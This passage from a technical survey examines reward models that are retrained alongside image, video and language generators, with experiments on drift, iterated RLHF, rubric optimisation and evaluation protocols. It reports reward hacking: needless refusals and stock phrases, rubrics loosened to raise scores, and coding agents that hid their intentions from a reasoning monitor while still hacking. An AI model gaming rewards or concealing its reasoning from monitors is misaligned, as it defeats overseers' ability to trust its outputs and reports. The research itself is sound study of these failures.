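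A model's own scores can also be as useful as those of a larger outside model. Jin and colleagues replaced BAGEL's understanding side with versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The generator reached 87.5 on T2I-CompBench when trained with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, 88.0 with a 32-billion one, and 88.4 with its own scores. The evaluator was also a Qwen model, so any resulting bias should have favoured the outside scorers.

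*UniCorn* (2026), another self-training method, reports a larger difference. A version that used a 235-billion-parameter model to build its training data scored 6.5 points lower than the version that built its own. The benchmark tests generation and understanding together, though, so it may favour a model whose generation and understanding are consistent with each other.

A learning scorer can also keep pace with the generator, and SOLACE provides the cleanest test of this. Kim and Cho compared the current generator as scorer with a frozen copy of the original:

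| Scorer | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Frozen copy | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Current generator | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The frozen copy provided most of the gain on GenEval but none in text accuracy. Kim and Cho suggest that as the generator improves, its self-confidence becomes more reliable. They also note that the frozen copy did not cause severe over-optimisation, so the better results from the updating model came with a greater risk of collapse.

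The evidence from Ask, Solve, Generate is less clear. With an untrained Solver, GenEval scores were 86 on BLIP3o and 83 on BAGEL, compared with 87 and 85 when the Solver kept learning. Training the Solver first and the Generator afterwards gave only 85 and 83, though this should also have helped if a better Solver gave better rewards. Training only the Proposer and Solver lowered GenEval by a point on both models, even though the Generator's adapter never changed. Unless the Solver's adapter also affects generation, one-point differences may be noise.

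Sharing weights may help understanding more than generation. When Zhou and colleagues ran MATE with two separate networks, the generation average rose by 2.1 points, about as much as with the shared network, Janus-Pro-1B. The understanding average fell by 0.9 points with separate networks but rose by 0.7 with the shared one. This is only suggestive, because the base models also differed.

Developers can also use self-scoring after training with an outside reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-GRPO with PickScore as the reward lowered its GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.54. Kim and Cho then trained the resulting model with SOLACE, and the score rose to 0.77. The model lost about two thirds of its PickScore gain, but SOLACE did more than undo the earlier training, since the final GenEval score was well above the original.

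## Does a retrained reward model stay tied to human preference?

Retraining keeps a reward model up to date with the policy's latest outputs, but it stays tied to human preference only if the training data also reflect what people prefer. Some self-scoring models have no such data. Even a reward model initially trained on thousands of human comparisons can drift from them.

### Three kinds of drift

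**The scale of the scores can change while their order stays the same.** Suppose a reward model scores four bicycle pictures 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 early in training, and after retraining scores them 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6. Each new score is twice the old one plus 1, so the reward model agrees with people as often as before, and GRPO calculates the same advantages. But a fixed target score, such as the 0.9 in Su and colleagues' early runs, would now be too easy to reach. If a method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, doubling the scores also has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so errors in the reward model have more influence.

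**The reward model can lose earlier preferences.** Suppose the original generator often drew bent wheels, and people marked those pictures down. After 1,000 steps the generator has stopped drawing them, so new comparisons differ only in colour and lighting. These comparisons don't reinforce what the reward model learned about wheels, so after retraining on them it may score bent and straight wheels equally. GRPO would then no longer discourage bent wheels, and they could return.

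**A retrained reward model can start to measure something other than human preference.** Suppose all the reference pictures show bicycles in bright studio light, while the generator produces street scenes. A discriminator can tell them apart by the lighting alone, so it scores a dull studio picture higher than a beautiful one of a bicycle in the rain. The score correctly reflects resemblance to the references, but people may still prefer the picture in the rain. Similarly, Adv-GRPO's anime references turned a general image generator into an anime generator.

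### Four rounds of simulated human feedback

The closest controlled evidence comes from small language models, not from image or video generators. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied reward models retrained over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a 7-billion-parameter model replacing the human labellers.

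The policy had 410 million parameters. In each round it generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. A new reward model with 70 million parameters was trained on these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Because the large model could also score the policy's later answers, Wolf and colleagues could detect overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the large model's score falls.

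In the first round, the large model's score collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round stayed above zero even at high divergence. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the large model's over the rounds. However, most methods gained less after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

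Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure. The first was how to combine labels from different rounds. Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Training on only the latest labels worked less well, and training on a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round was only slightly better.

This suggests that forgetting was not the main problem. If the older labels had helped mainly by preserving earlier preferences, the mixed sample should have brought much of the same benefit as the full collection. Most of the full collection's advantage probably came from having more labels, four times as many as the latest batch by the fourth round. However, the mixed sample had fewer labels for the newest answers, which may have hidden some of the benefit of including older ones.

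They also tried combining the reward models themselves. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights from all rounds gave no clear gain over using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to training on all the labels.

Finally, they varied where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the policy continued from the end of the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

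Wolf and colleagues attribute the failed recovery to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the policy still sometimes produces, so a better reward model may not help once the policy has stopped producing them.

Adv-GRPO and CoRe never reset the generator to its original weights, so they most resemble the least successful option in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But they also update the reward model every few steps, which gives the generator less time to exploit any one version of it. The experiment does not show which factor matters more.

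More rounds may not solve the problem either. Ideally, the process would reach a reward model that stays the same when developers retrain it on the outputs of a policy optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning can violate this, because a slight change in scores may make a very different answer score highest.

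### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid collecting new labels by changing how much each old one counts. If people compared answers a and b from the original policy π₁, and the current policy is π, the pair receives the weight

w = π(a) π(b) / (π₁(a) π₁(b)).

If the current policy is four times as likely as the original to write a and half as likely to write b, the pair counts double. If it is half as likely as the original to write each answer, the pair counts a quarter as much. Training the reward model therefore gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs.

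Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labelled pairs, this weighting makes the reward model as accurate on the current policy's outputs as its network design allows. Ordinary training lacks this guarantee, even with unlimited labels from the original policy, because a network that can't be accurate on every output will be most accurate on the common ones, and those change during training.

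They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They mainly compared this with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, using a fixed reward model. Another method, RLP-SPG, collected fresh answers from the current policy and gave them synthetic labels. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model, again used in place of human labellers, preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

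| Reward model | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (PPO) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Fresh answers, synthetic labels | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Old labels, reweighted | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Reweighting beat the fixed reward model in all four settings. In a further test, where GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training data and judged the results, reweighting raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

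But at each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and much of the gain may come from that change. In a single-run comparison, PPO achieved 59.6%, PPO with the moving reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

Ackermann and colleagues also used much flatter weights than the theory does. Extreme weights make training noisy, so they raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which makes a pair with a weight of one million count only 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of one. The correction may still matter because long answers can have far more extreme weights, but the proof doesn't cover the flattened weights.

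This method would be hard to apply to diffusion models because the exact probability of a finished image is unknown. Many preference datasets also contain images from several generators.

### Fresh samples without fresh labels

A human comparison contains a pair of outputs, x, and a judgement, y, about which is better. The probability of seeing a particular comparison is

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

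When the policy changes, p(x) changes with it, and fresh samples provide information about the new p(x). They contain no information about p(y | x), the probability that people prefer one output to the other. **Fresh samples without fresh labels tell the reward model where the policy is, but not what people think of it there.**

Suppose a generator starts making bicycles with neon reflections, a style missing from the old labels. Its developers collect 100 of these pictures, pair each with a reference, and train a discriminator with the reference automatically labelled as better in every pair. If people would prefer the neon picture in 60 of the pairs, 60 of the 100 labels contradict human preference. Collecting 10,000 more pictures would help the discriminator recognise neon reflections, but the labels would still be wrong at the same rate.

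RLP-SPG is the closest test of this argument. It learned from the policy's latest answers but still did worse than ordinary PPO in three of the four settings, so this did not guarantee an improvement. The evidence is limited because Ackermann and colleagues had to write their own version of the method, and its results varied widely between runs on the smaller summarisation model.

Labels collected on old outputs can still be useful for new ones. If people disliked bent wheels in the original pictures, they will probably dislike them under neon light too, and a good reward model may generalise correctly. HPSv3++ relies partly on such generalisation when it combines human preferences with unlabelled images from reinforcement-learning runs. The risk of error is greatest when the policy produces outputs unlike any in the old comparisons.

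### The case against stale feedback

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for updating the model that gives feedback to a policy. Its method, ECHO, trains language-model agents together with a critic. This critic writes advice, unlike the critics described earlier, which predict future reward.

The agent first attempts a task and receives a score from the environment. The critic writes eight pieces of advice, and the agent makes a new attempt with each. GRPO rewards the agent for its new scores and the critic for the improvement. If the score rises from s to s′, the critic's reward is

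log((1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′)).

The critic receives a reward of 0.05 for an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.29 for an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95. This encourages it to find the small faults left in good attempts.

Li and colleagues found that the agent's typical mistakes changed during training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe failed attempts and compared the descriptions from early, middle and late training. In the online shop WebShop and the search task DeepSearch, the most common failures changed clearly. In the household game ALFWorld and the science simulator SciWorld, failures were more varied and some persisted throughout.

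They then froze the critic and left the rest of ECHO unchanged. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO with a learning critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered every score, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld the frozen critic did worse than no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, freezing the critic also lowered all four scores, but only the SciWorld score fell below that of ordinary GRPO.

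The frozen critic appears never to have been trained as a critic, so some of the gap may come from this lack of training rather than from outdated feedback. WebShop gives better evidence of staleness, because the run with the frozen critic looked strong early and fell behind later. Training a critic for the first half of the run and then freezing it would separate the two explanations.

ECHO also leaves the definition of success unchanged. It rewards both the agent and the critic using the environment's score, and Li and colleagues warn that both could learn that score's errors. Their results therefore support updating the advice on how to succeed, but they don't show that developers can safely update the measure of success.

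### A rubric that becomes easier to satisfy

The measure of success does change in *DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), which improves a language model by editing two sets of written instructions without changing the model's weights. The model follows one set to answer questions and the other to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, for scoring the answers.

The simplest way to update both is to keep any edit that raises the score, but making the rubric easier also raises it. Suppose a rubric for the bicycle picture has four equally weighted criteria, and the picture fails only the one about straight wheels, so it scores 0.75. Removing that criterion raises the score to 1 without changing the picture.

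Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing two versions that proposed changes to the rubric instructions in the same way but accepted them by different rules. One version accepted a change only if it raised the current answers' score. The other, DecoEvo, accepted a change only if it made the rubrics cover more of the task's requirements or better distinguish answers with nearly equal scores. To test how well a rubric distinguished two such answers, a model chose the better one before it saw the rubric.

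On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, GPT-4o scored 40.9 without optimisation and 41.7 when only the answering instructions changed. It scored 40.3 when rubrics were selected by the answers' score and 45.3 with DecoEvo. These scores come from the benchmark's own rubrics, which were not used in optimisation. With rubrics selected by the answers' score, the benchmark score rose at first and then fell, but the internal score was still 89.1 at the end.

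Across five benchmarks and three language models, selecting rubrics by the answers' score did worse than keeping the rubric instructions fixed in 13 of 15 cases, and worse than no optimisation in seven. The resulting rubrics also overlapped less with HealthBench's own. On a measure that accounts for both missing and unnecessary criteria, they scored 38.3%, compared with 44.6% for rubrics from the fixed instructions and 56.9% for DecoEvo's.

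This resembles the self-confirming scorer in the earlier colour example. DecoEvo avoids that loop without new human labels. But the same frozen language model writes answers, writes rubrics and checks them, so a fault it never detects could pass every check.

### How much evidence is there for shared blind spots?

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a broader theory of such failures, in which reward hacking has three causes. A reward compresses many human goals into a simple score, strong optimisation finds outputs that exploit what the score leaves out, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. They claim that this mutual adaptation often preserves shared blind spots instead of removing them.

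The survey presents the claim about shared blind spots as a hypothesis and does not test it with its own experiment. It cites two studies when introducing it. In one, Wolf and colleagues found that reward models came closer to the simulated human preferences over successive rounds. Some errors remained, but the results don't show that the policy and reward model converge on the same ones.

The other study, by Baker and colleagues, used a language model to monitor the reasoning of coding agents. The monitor was good at detecting reward hacking, but when training also rewarded agents for satisfying the monitor, they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to hack. This is good evidence that a policy can adapt to its evaluator, but it doesn't show the two adapting to each other. DecoEvo's comparison is closer to the survey's claim, because its rubrics changed in response to the answers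 and got worse.

The survey also overstates a result from URPO, a method that trains one language model to both answer and judge. It cites URPO as confirmation that human preference data are a strict prerequisite for this kind of training. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, when trained without preference data and about 85 when trained with them. But it had started at 57.2, so its judgement improved slightly even without the data. Lu and colleagues also limit their conclusion to training that starts from a base model, which has had no instruction training.

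Co-adaptation is therefore a plausible risk with some supporting evidence, mostly from text. Wang and colleagues still recommend updating evaluators to handle distribution shift, provided that something outside the loop constrains them.

### What different anchors can and cannot do

That outside constraint is an anchor. The main options differ in the errors they can correct:

| Anchor | What it helps prevent | What it cannot detect | Cost | Method that uses it |
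|---|---|---|---|---|
| New human labels | Outdated judgements of new outputs | Faults that labellers miss or never see | High, and training may have to wait | Seedream 2.0 |
| Old human labels | Forgetting of earlier preferences | What people think of unfamiliar outputs | Low once collected | URPO |
| Reference images | Visible flaws that the references lack | Whether a difference from the references is an improvement | Moderate, for collecting or generating good images | Adv-GRPO |
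| Checkable answers | Rewards for wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning and qualities that no rule covers | Low per answer, but only some tasks have them | SPARK |
| A frozen judge | Changes in the standard during training | Its own blind spots | Computing time for every output | MATE |
| None | No particular error | Errors that the generator and scorer share | Lowest | SUDER |

Only new human labels directly show what people think of new outputs. But a reward model trained only on the latest labels may forget older preferences. Adding the old labels to the training set takes little effort, although training takes more compute as the collection grows.

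Reference images can reveal new flaws without human labelling, but the generator may also pick up flaws in the references, as possibly happened with CoRe's videos. A frozen judge can label any number of fresh outputs, but those labels reflect the judge's preferences. For example, the rewards that Hong and colleagues tested overlook structural artifacts, so a new reward model trained on their labels would overlook them too.

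Developers could spend less on new human labels by choosing carefully which pairs people compare. DecoEvo's judge evaluates answers that the current rubric scores almost equally, and replacing this selection method lowered GPT-4o's HealthBench score from 45.3 to 43.8. Image developers could likewise ask people to compare images that the reward model scores almost equally. They would also need some randomly chosen pairs, because a reward model that confidently overrates glaring red bicycles would never score them almost the same as plain ones.

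## How can progress be measured when the scorer itself changes?

A frozen reward model at least applies the same standard throughout training. If the reward model also learns, the average training reward can rise because the policy improved or the scorer became more lenient, and fall because the policy got worse or the scorer became stricter. Some researchers distrust the training reward even when the reward model is fixed. Huang and colleagues, for example, judged AlphaGRPO by its gains on outside benchmarks, "not policy reward values".

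### A flat curve with three meanings

Scores from different reward checkpoints have no common scale, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between images made from the same prompt. Retraining can therefore shift the scores by a different amount for each prompt. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the score of every bicycle picture and subtracts 0.2 from the score of every portrait. The reward model's preferences stay the same, but the average reward rises in a batch full of bicycles and falls in a batch full of portraits.

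A flat reward is just as hard to interpret. The policy may now match the data, in which case an ideal discriminator gives every image the same score. The policy may also have stalled, or the policy and the reward model may be cycling.

Developers can distinguish these cases by saving the policy and the reward model at regular intervals and scoring every saved policy's images with every saved reward model. The tables below show invented results for two runs, with policy checkpoints P1 to P3 and reward checkpoints R1 to R3. All scores are averages over the same prompts. The bold diagonal shows the reward that the developers saw during training.

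| Run A | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| P2 | 0.70 | **0.50** | 0.32 |
| P3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | **0.50** |

| Run B | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| P2 | 0.70 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| P3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | **0.50** |

Both training curves are flat at 0.50. In run A, the scores increase from top to bottom in every column, so the policy improved according to all three reward models. The curve stayed flat because the scorer became stricter as fast as the policy improved.

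In run B, R1 scores P2 highest, R2 scores P3 highest, and R3 scores P1 highest. Perhaps P1 makes pale bicycles, P2 glaring ones, and P3 ones in deep shadow, and each reward model overrates the next style. Training against R3 would then lead back to pale bicycles. If the policy had stalled instead, the scores within each column would all be the same.

Scores can be compared reliably only within a column. Adding 100 to every score from R2 would not change its preferences, but the training curve would go from 0.50 to 100.50 and back to 0.50. Developers can avoid this problem by calculating a win rate for each reward checkpoint, which is the share of prompts for which P3's picture scores higher than P1's. Adding the same amount to both pictures' scores doesn't change the win rate, even if that amount differs between prompts.

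### What cross-scoring can miss

*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson et al., 2018) used this kind of tournament to evaluate GANs. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), one tournament used 20 checkpoints of the generator and discriminator from a single training run on photographs of house numbers. In each match, a discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones. The generators' win rates tracked training progress about as well as a score based on a house-number classifier.

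Olsson and colleagues also used the match results to give each model a skill rating, as in chess. But a single rating can hide a cycle. In run B, each policy averages 0.50 across the three reward models, just as a stalled policy would, so developers need to look at the whole table.

Every column can rise just because the generator learns to imitate the reference images, which reward checkpoints from the same run usually share. P3 has also trained against R1 and R2, so it may have learned to exploit a fault that all three reward models share. Reward checkpoints from a second run with a different random seed are a better test, because the policy never trained against them.

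Scoring old policies' outputs with new reward models can reveal forgetting in the reward models, for example if R3 scores P1's bent wheels as highly as P3's straight ones.

Developers also have to save everything a score depends on. CoRe's reward head uses the generator's internal features, so a saved head is useless without the generator weights from the same step.

### Frozen reward models as a gold standard

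Developers can also check progress with a frozen reward model that isn't used in training. Researchers often call its score the gold score and the training reward the proxy score, although for images the gold score usually comes from another imperfect network.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, built a gold score from three frozen models, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divided each model's score by its score for the original generator and averaged the results, so the original generator has a gold score of 1.00. Their method repairs GRPO's clipping rule, which rarely limits updates that favour high-scoring images when GRPO is used on image generators. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

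| Training reward | Proxy before | Proxy, Flow-GRPO | Gold, Flow-GRPO | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |

The gold score showed the damage from the two rule-based rewards. For these runs, Wang and colleagues also plotted PickScore during training, and it fell sharply under Flow-GRPO as the proxy score rose. The text-accuracy row is a fair comparison of the two methods because their proxy scores are nearly equal. Otherwise, the method that had learned less might look better because its generator had changed less. With a co-evolving reward, developers can make the same comparison only by scoring both policies with one saved reward model.

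When PickScore was the training reward, the gold score rose by 16% even though the images showed clear reward hacking. Flow-GRPO produced bodies with distorted proportions and nearly identical faces across random seeds. The gold score rates each image separately, so it cannot detect that they look alike. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were also trained on similar data, people's choices between images from older generators, so they probably share some biases.

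The 16% comes from a ratio of two ImageReward scores, which has no meaning because ImageReward's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would leave its preferences unchanged but lower the gold score in this run from 1.16 to 1.11.

Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images and clearly preferred the quality of GRPO-Guard's images. They did this for the GenEval and text-accuracy runs but not for the PickScore runs, where the gold score is least reliable.

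### Benchmarks age too

Benchmarks with automatic scoring also depend on frozen models. GenEval uses an object detector trained on ordinary photographs, and CLIP to check colours. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GenEval still agrees with people, using 23,226 human judgements of images from eight generators, with three judgements per image. The table lists six of the generators, from older to newer.

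| Generator | GenEval score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The automatic score was within about three points of the human score for the oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and BAGEL, while people ranked it first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. In one example, the detector recognised an older generator's dining table but classified BAGEL's as a bench. The benchmark is also nearly saturated, since Gemini reached a human score of 96.7 when given more detailed versions of the prompts.

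Drift matters even when researchers compare two versions of the same generator. For at least 8.9% of BAGEL's images, people judged the image correct but the detector and CLIP together rejected it. Training could therefore raise BAGEL's GenEval score by several points just by making correct images easier for the detector to recognise. Thawkar and colleagues reported a three-point gain for BAGEL, which is well within this range. The human study did not include generators trained on GenEval itself, so it does not show how often this happens.

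A smaller audit found a similar result. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for prompts with several objects and relations, used GPT-5.5 to check 227 images that GenEval had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) correct. Because the audit covered only rejected images, it doesn't measure how often GenEval accepts wrong ones.

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each containing three to ten elements, such as objects, colours, counts and relations. Even the best generator got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts, according to human annotators. To score an image automatically, a vision-language model answers a question about each element, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the right answers. Suppose the probabilities for the bicycle prompt are 0.95 for the bicycle, 0.95 for its red colour, 0.90 for leaning, 0.95 for the door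 and 0.10 for its blue colour. Their ordinary average is 0.77, but their geometric mean is 0.60, because one very low probability reduces a geometric mean more.

A newer scorer will also become less accurate as generators change. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision-language models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, by asking each whether an image matched its prompt. Each model agreed well with people on images from generators released before it, and less well on images from later ones. Asking about each element of the prompt separately reduced the decline. Reinforcement learning also changes the generator, so it could cause the same distribution shift within a single training run.

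### Accuracy on a fixed test set

Developers can also test the reward model itself on pairs of images that people have already compared. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected 1,000 such pairs for each of four tasks. Random guessing would get 50% of them right:

| Reward model or judge | Accuracy on text-to-image pairs |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
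| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

These pairs are harder than typical ones because Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which nearly all of nine AI judges agreed. They also removed pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which helps explain why human agreement on the remaining pairs is about 95%. Even so, the older reward models' scores are low enough to cast doubt on any gold score built from them.

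The overall accuracy overstates how well a judge would do in GRPO, which compares images from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

To check whether a judge's test accuracy predicts its usefulness, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the best of eight outputs. More accurate judges chose better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task. When GPT-5 chose, for example, FLUX's score on another benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. But choosing the best of eight is very weak optimisation. Its KL divergence from the original generator is at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, while the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' language-model experiments came at about 200.

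Two reward models can have nearly equal test accuracy and still train generators differently. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models by keeping the image the same and changing the prompt. For a picture of a red bicycle and a blue door, for example, the correct description should score higher than one with the colours swapped. HPSv3 was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the vision-language model it was built from. Training that model on human preferences raised its accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs from 56.6% to 66.8% but made it worse at checking what an image contains.

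They then added pairs with one image and two prompts to the training data for a new reward model. Its accuracy on ImageReward's test pairs was 66.3%, almost the same as HPSv3's. But when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward model, the new one led to higher GenEval scores throughout training. When prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background, the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one. These results show that accuracy on preference pairs alone cannot predict what a generator will learn. They do not prove that the new reward model is better in every respect, because GenEval tests the same skills as the added pairs.

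### Counting hacked answers

Another approach is to track the training reward alongside a stronger judge's assessments. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The training rewards were simple fixed rules. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged each answer using the image, the question, its risk label and a reference answer.

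The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's answers that the judge labelled as reward hacking, such as needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignore the image.

| Training | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, stress test | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% | – |
| GRPO, outcome-only reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| GRPO, answer-aware reward | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

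The fall from 67.2% to 45.5% comes from an extreme test whose reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for most other answers, whether or not the question was risky. The result also applies only to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In the same test, the rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with another algorithm, RLOO, so larger models were not consistently more resistant.

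The other two rows use more ordinary rewards. The outcome-only reward mainly checks whether the model refused, and the answer-aware reward also compares the answer's words with the reference. With these rewards, larger models did have lower hacking rates, but a low rate does not mean training helped. With the outcome-only reward, the judge labelled 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers as hacking, but scored 54.9% of all its answers below those it gave before reinforcement learning.

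Yao and colleagues also calculated the hacking rate among just the answers whose training reward had risen. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall rate, which they take as proof that reinforcement learning created new failures. The higher rate shows that the reward gains were concentrated in hacked answers, but the original model may already have made some of the same mistakes. For example, if the original model used a long sentence to refuse a question needlessly, and the trained model refuses it in a short one, the length penalty shrinks and the reward can rise. Labelling the original model's answers in the same way would show which failures are new.

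The policies, the judge and the model that wrote the reference answers all belong to the Qwen family, so they may share blind spots. In another test, on chart questions, adding Qwen3-VL-235B's verdicts to the training reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the same model also measured that rate, so it was no longer a held-out judge.

### The limits of human comparison

Human comparisons are the most direct evidence of human preference, but they are slow and can cover only a few prompts. With 100 comparisons, as in the GRPO-Guard study, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 comparisons. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair this precisely would take more than 17,000 comparisons.

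That is about as many ratings as Hu and colleagues collected for three of their tasks. They paid annotators $85 an hour, obtained three ratings for each pair and discarded about half of the pairs. Developers of a co-evolving reward can save effort by comparing only an early, a middle and a late checkpoint.

Side-by-side comparisons can also miss a loss of variety. Someone who sees one portrait from each generator cannot tell that one generator always draws the same face. Evaluators would need to see several images from each generator at once.

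### A protocol for co-evolving rewards

A good evaluation combines several checks because each one can fail. Developers should set aside several hundred prompts before training and use the same starting noise for each prompt at every checkpoint. They should save the policy and the reward model together, then score the images from every saved policy with every saved reward model, ideally including reward models from another run. With 20 checkpoints and 500 prompts, a single run produces 10,000 images, and scoring each image with all 20 of that run's reward models produces 200,000 scores.

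A judge from another model family should score the same images. For Adv-GRPO, which used references from Qwen-Image, this rules out a Qwen judge. Developers should also compare the judge's choices with human ones early and late in training. If it agrees with people on 75% of early pairs but only 60% of late ones, it has become less reliable during the run.

Diversity needs its own measure, calculated over groups of images, as in DivGenBench. Video also needs a measure of motion, since static videos can score well on consistency.

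Developers should repeat each run with different random seeds. In Yang and colleagues' video tests, the standard method had a standard deviation of 21 points. If two methods both varied that much, the difference between their three-run averages would have a standard error of about 17 points, so even a 30-point gap could be due to chance.

Two control runs can test whether the reward updates and the anchors are needed. The first trains the reward model on the original generator's images, then freezes it and keeps every anchor and training setting the same. If the full method does no better than this control on held-out measures, updating the reward added nothing. The second keeps updating the reward but removes the anchors. A discriminator still needs reference images to learn from, so methods that use one lose only the constraints on the generator, such as the KL penalty or CoRe's kernel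 anchor. If this control does as well as the full method over an equally long run, those constraints were unnecessary.
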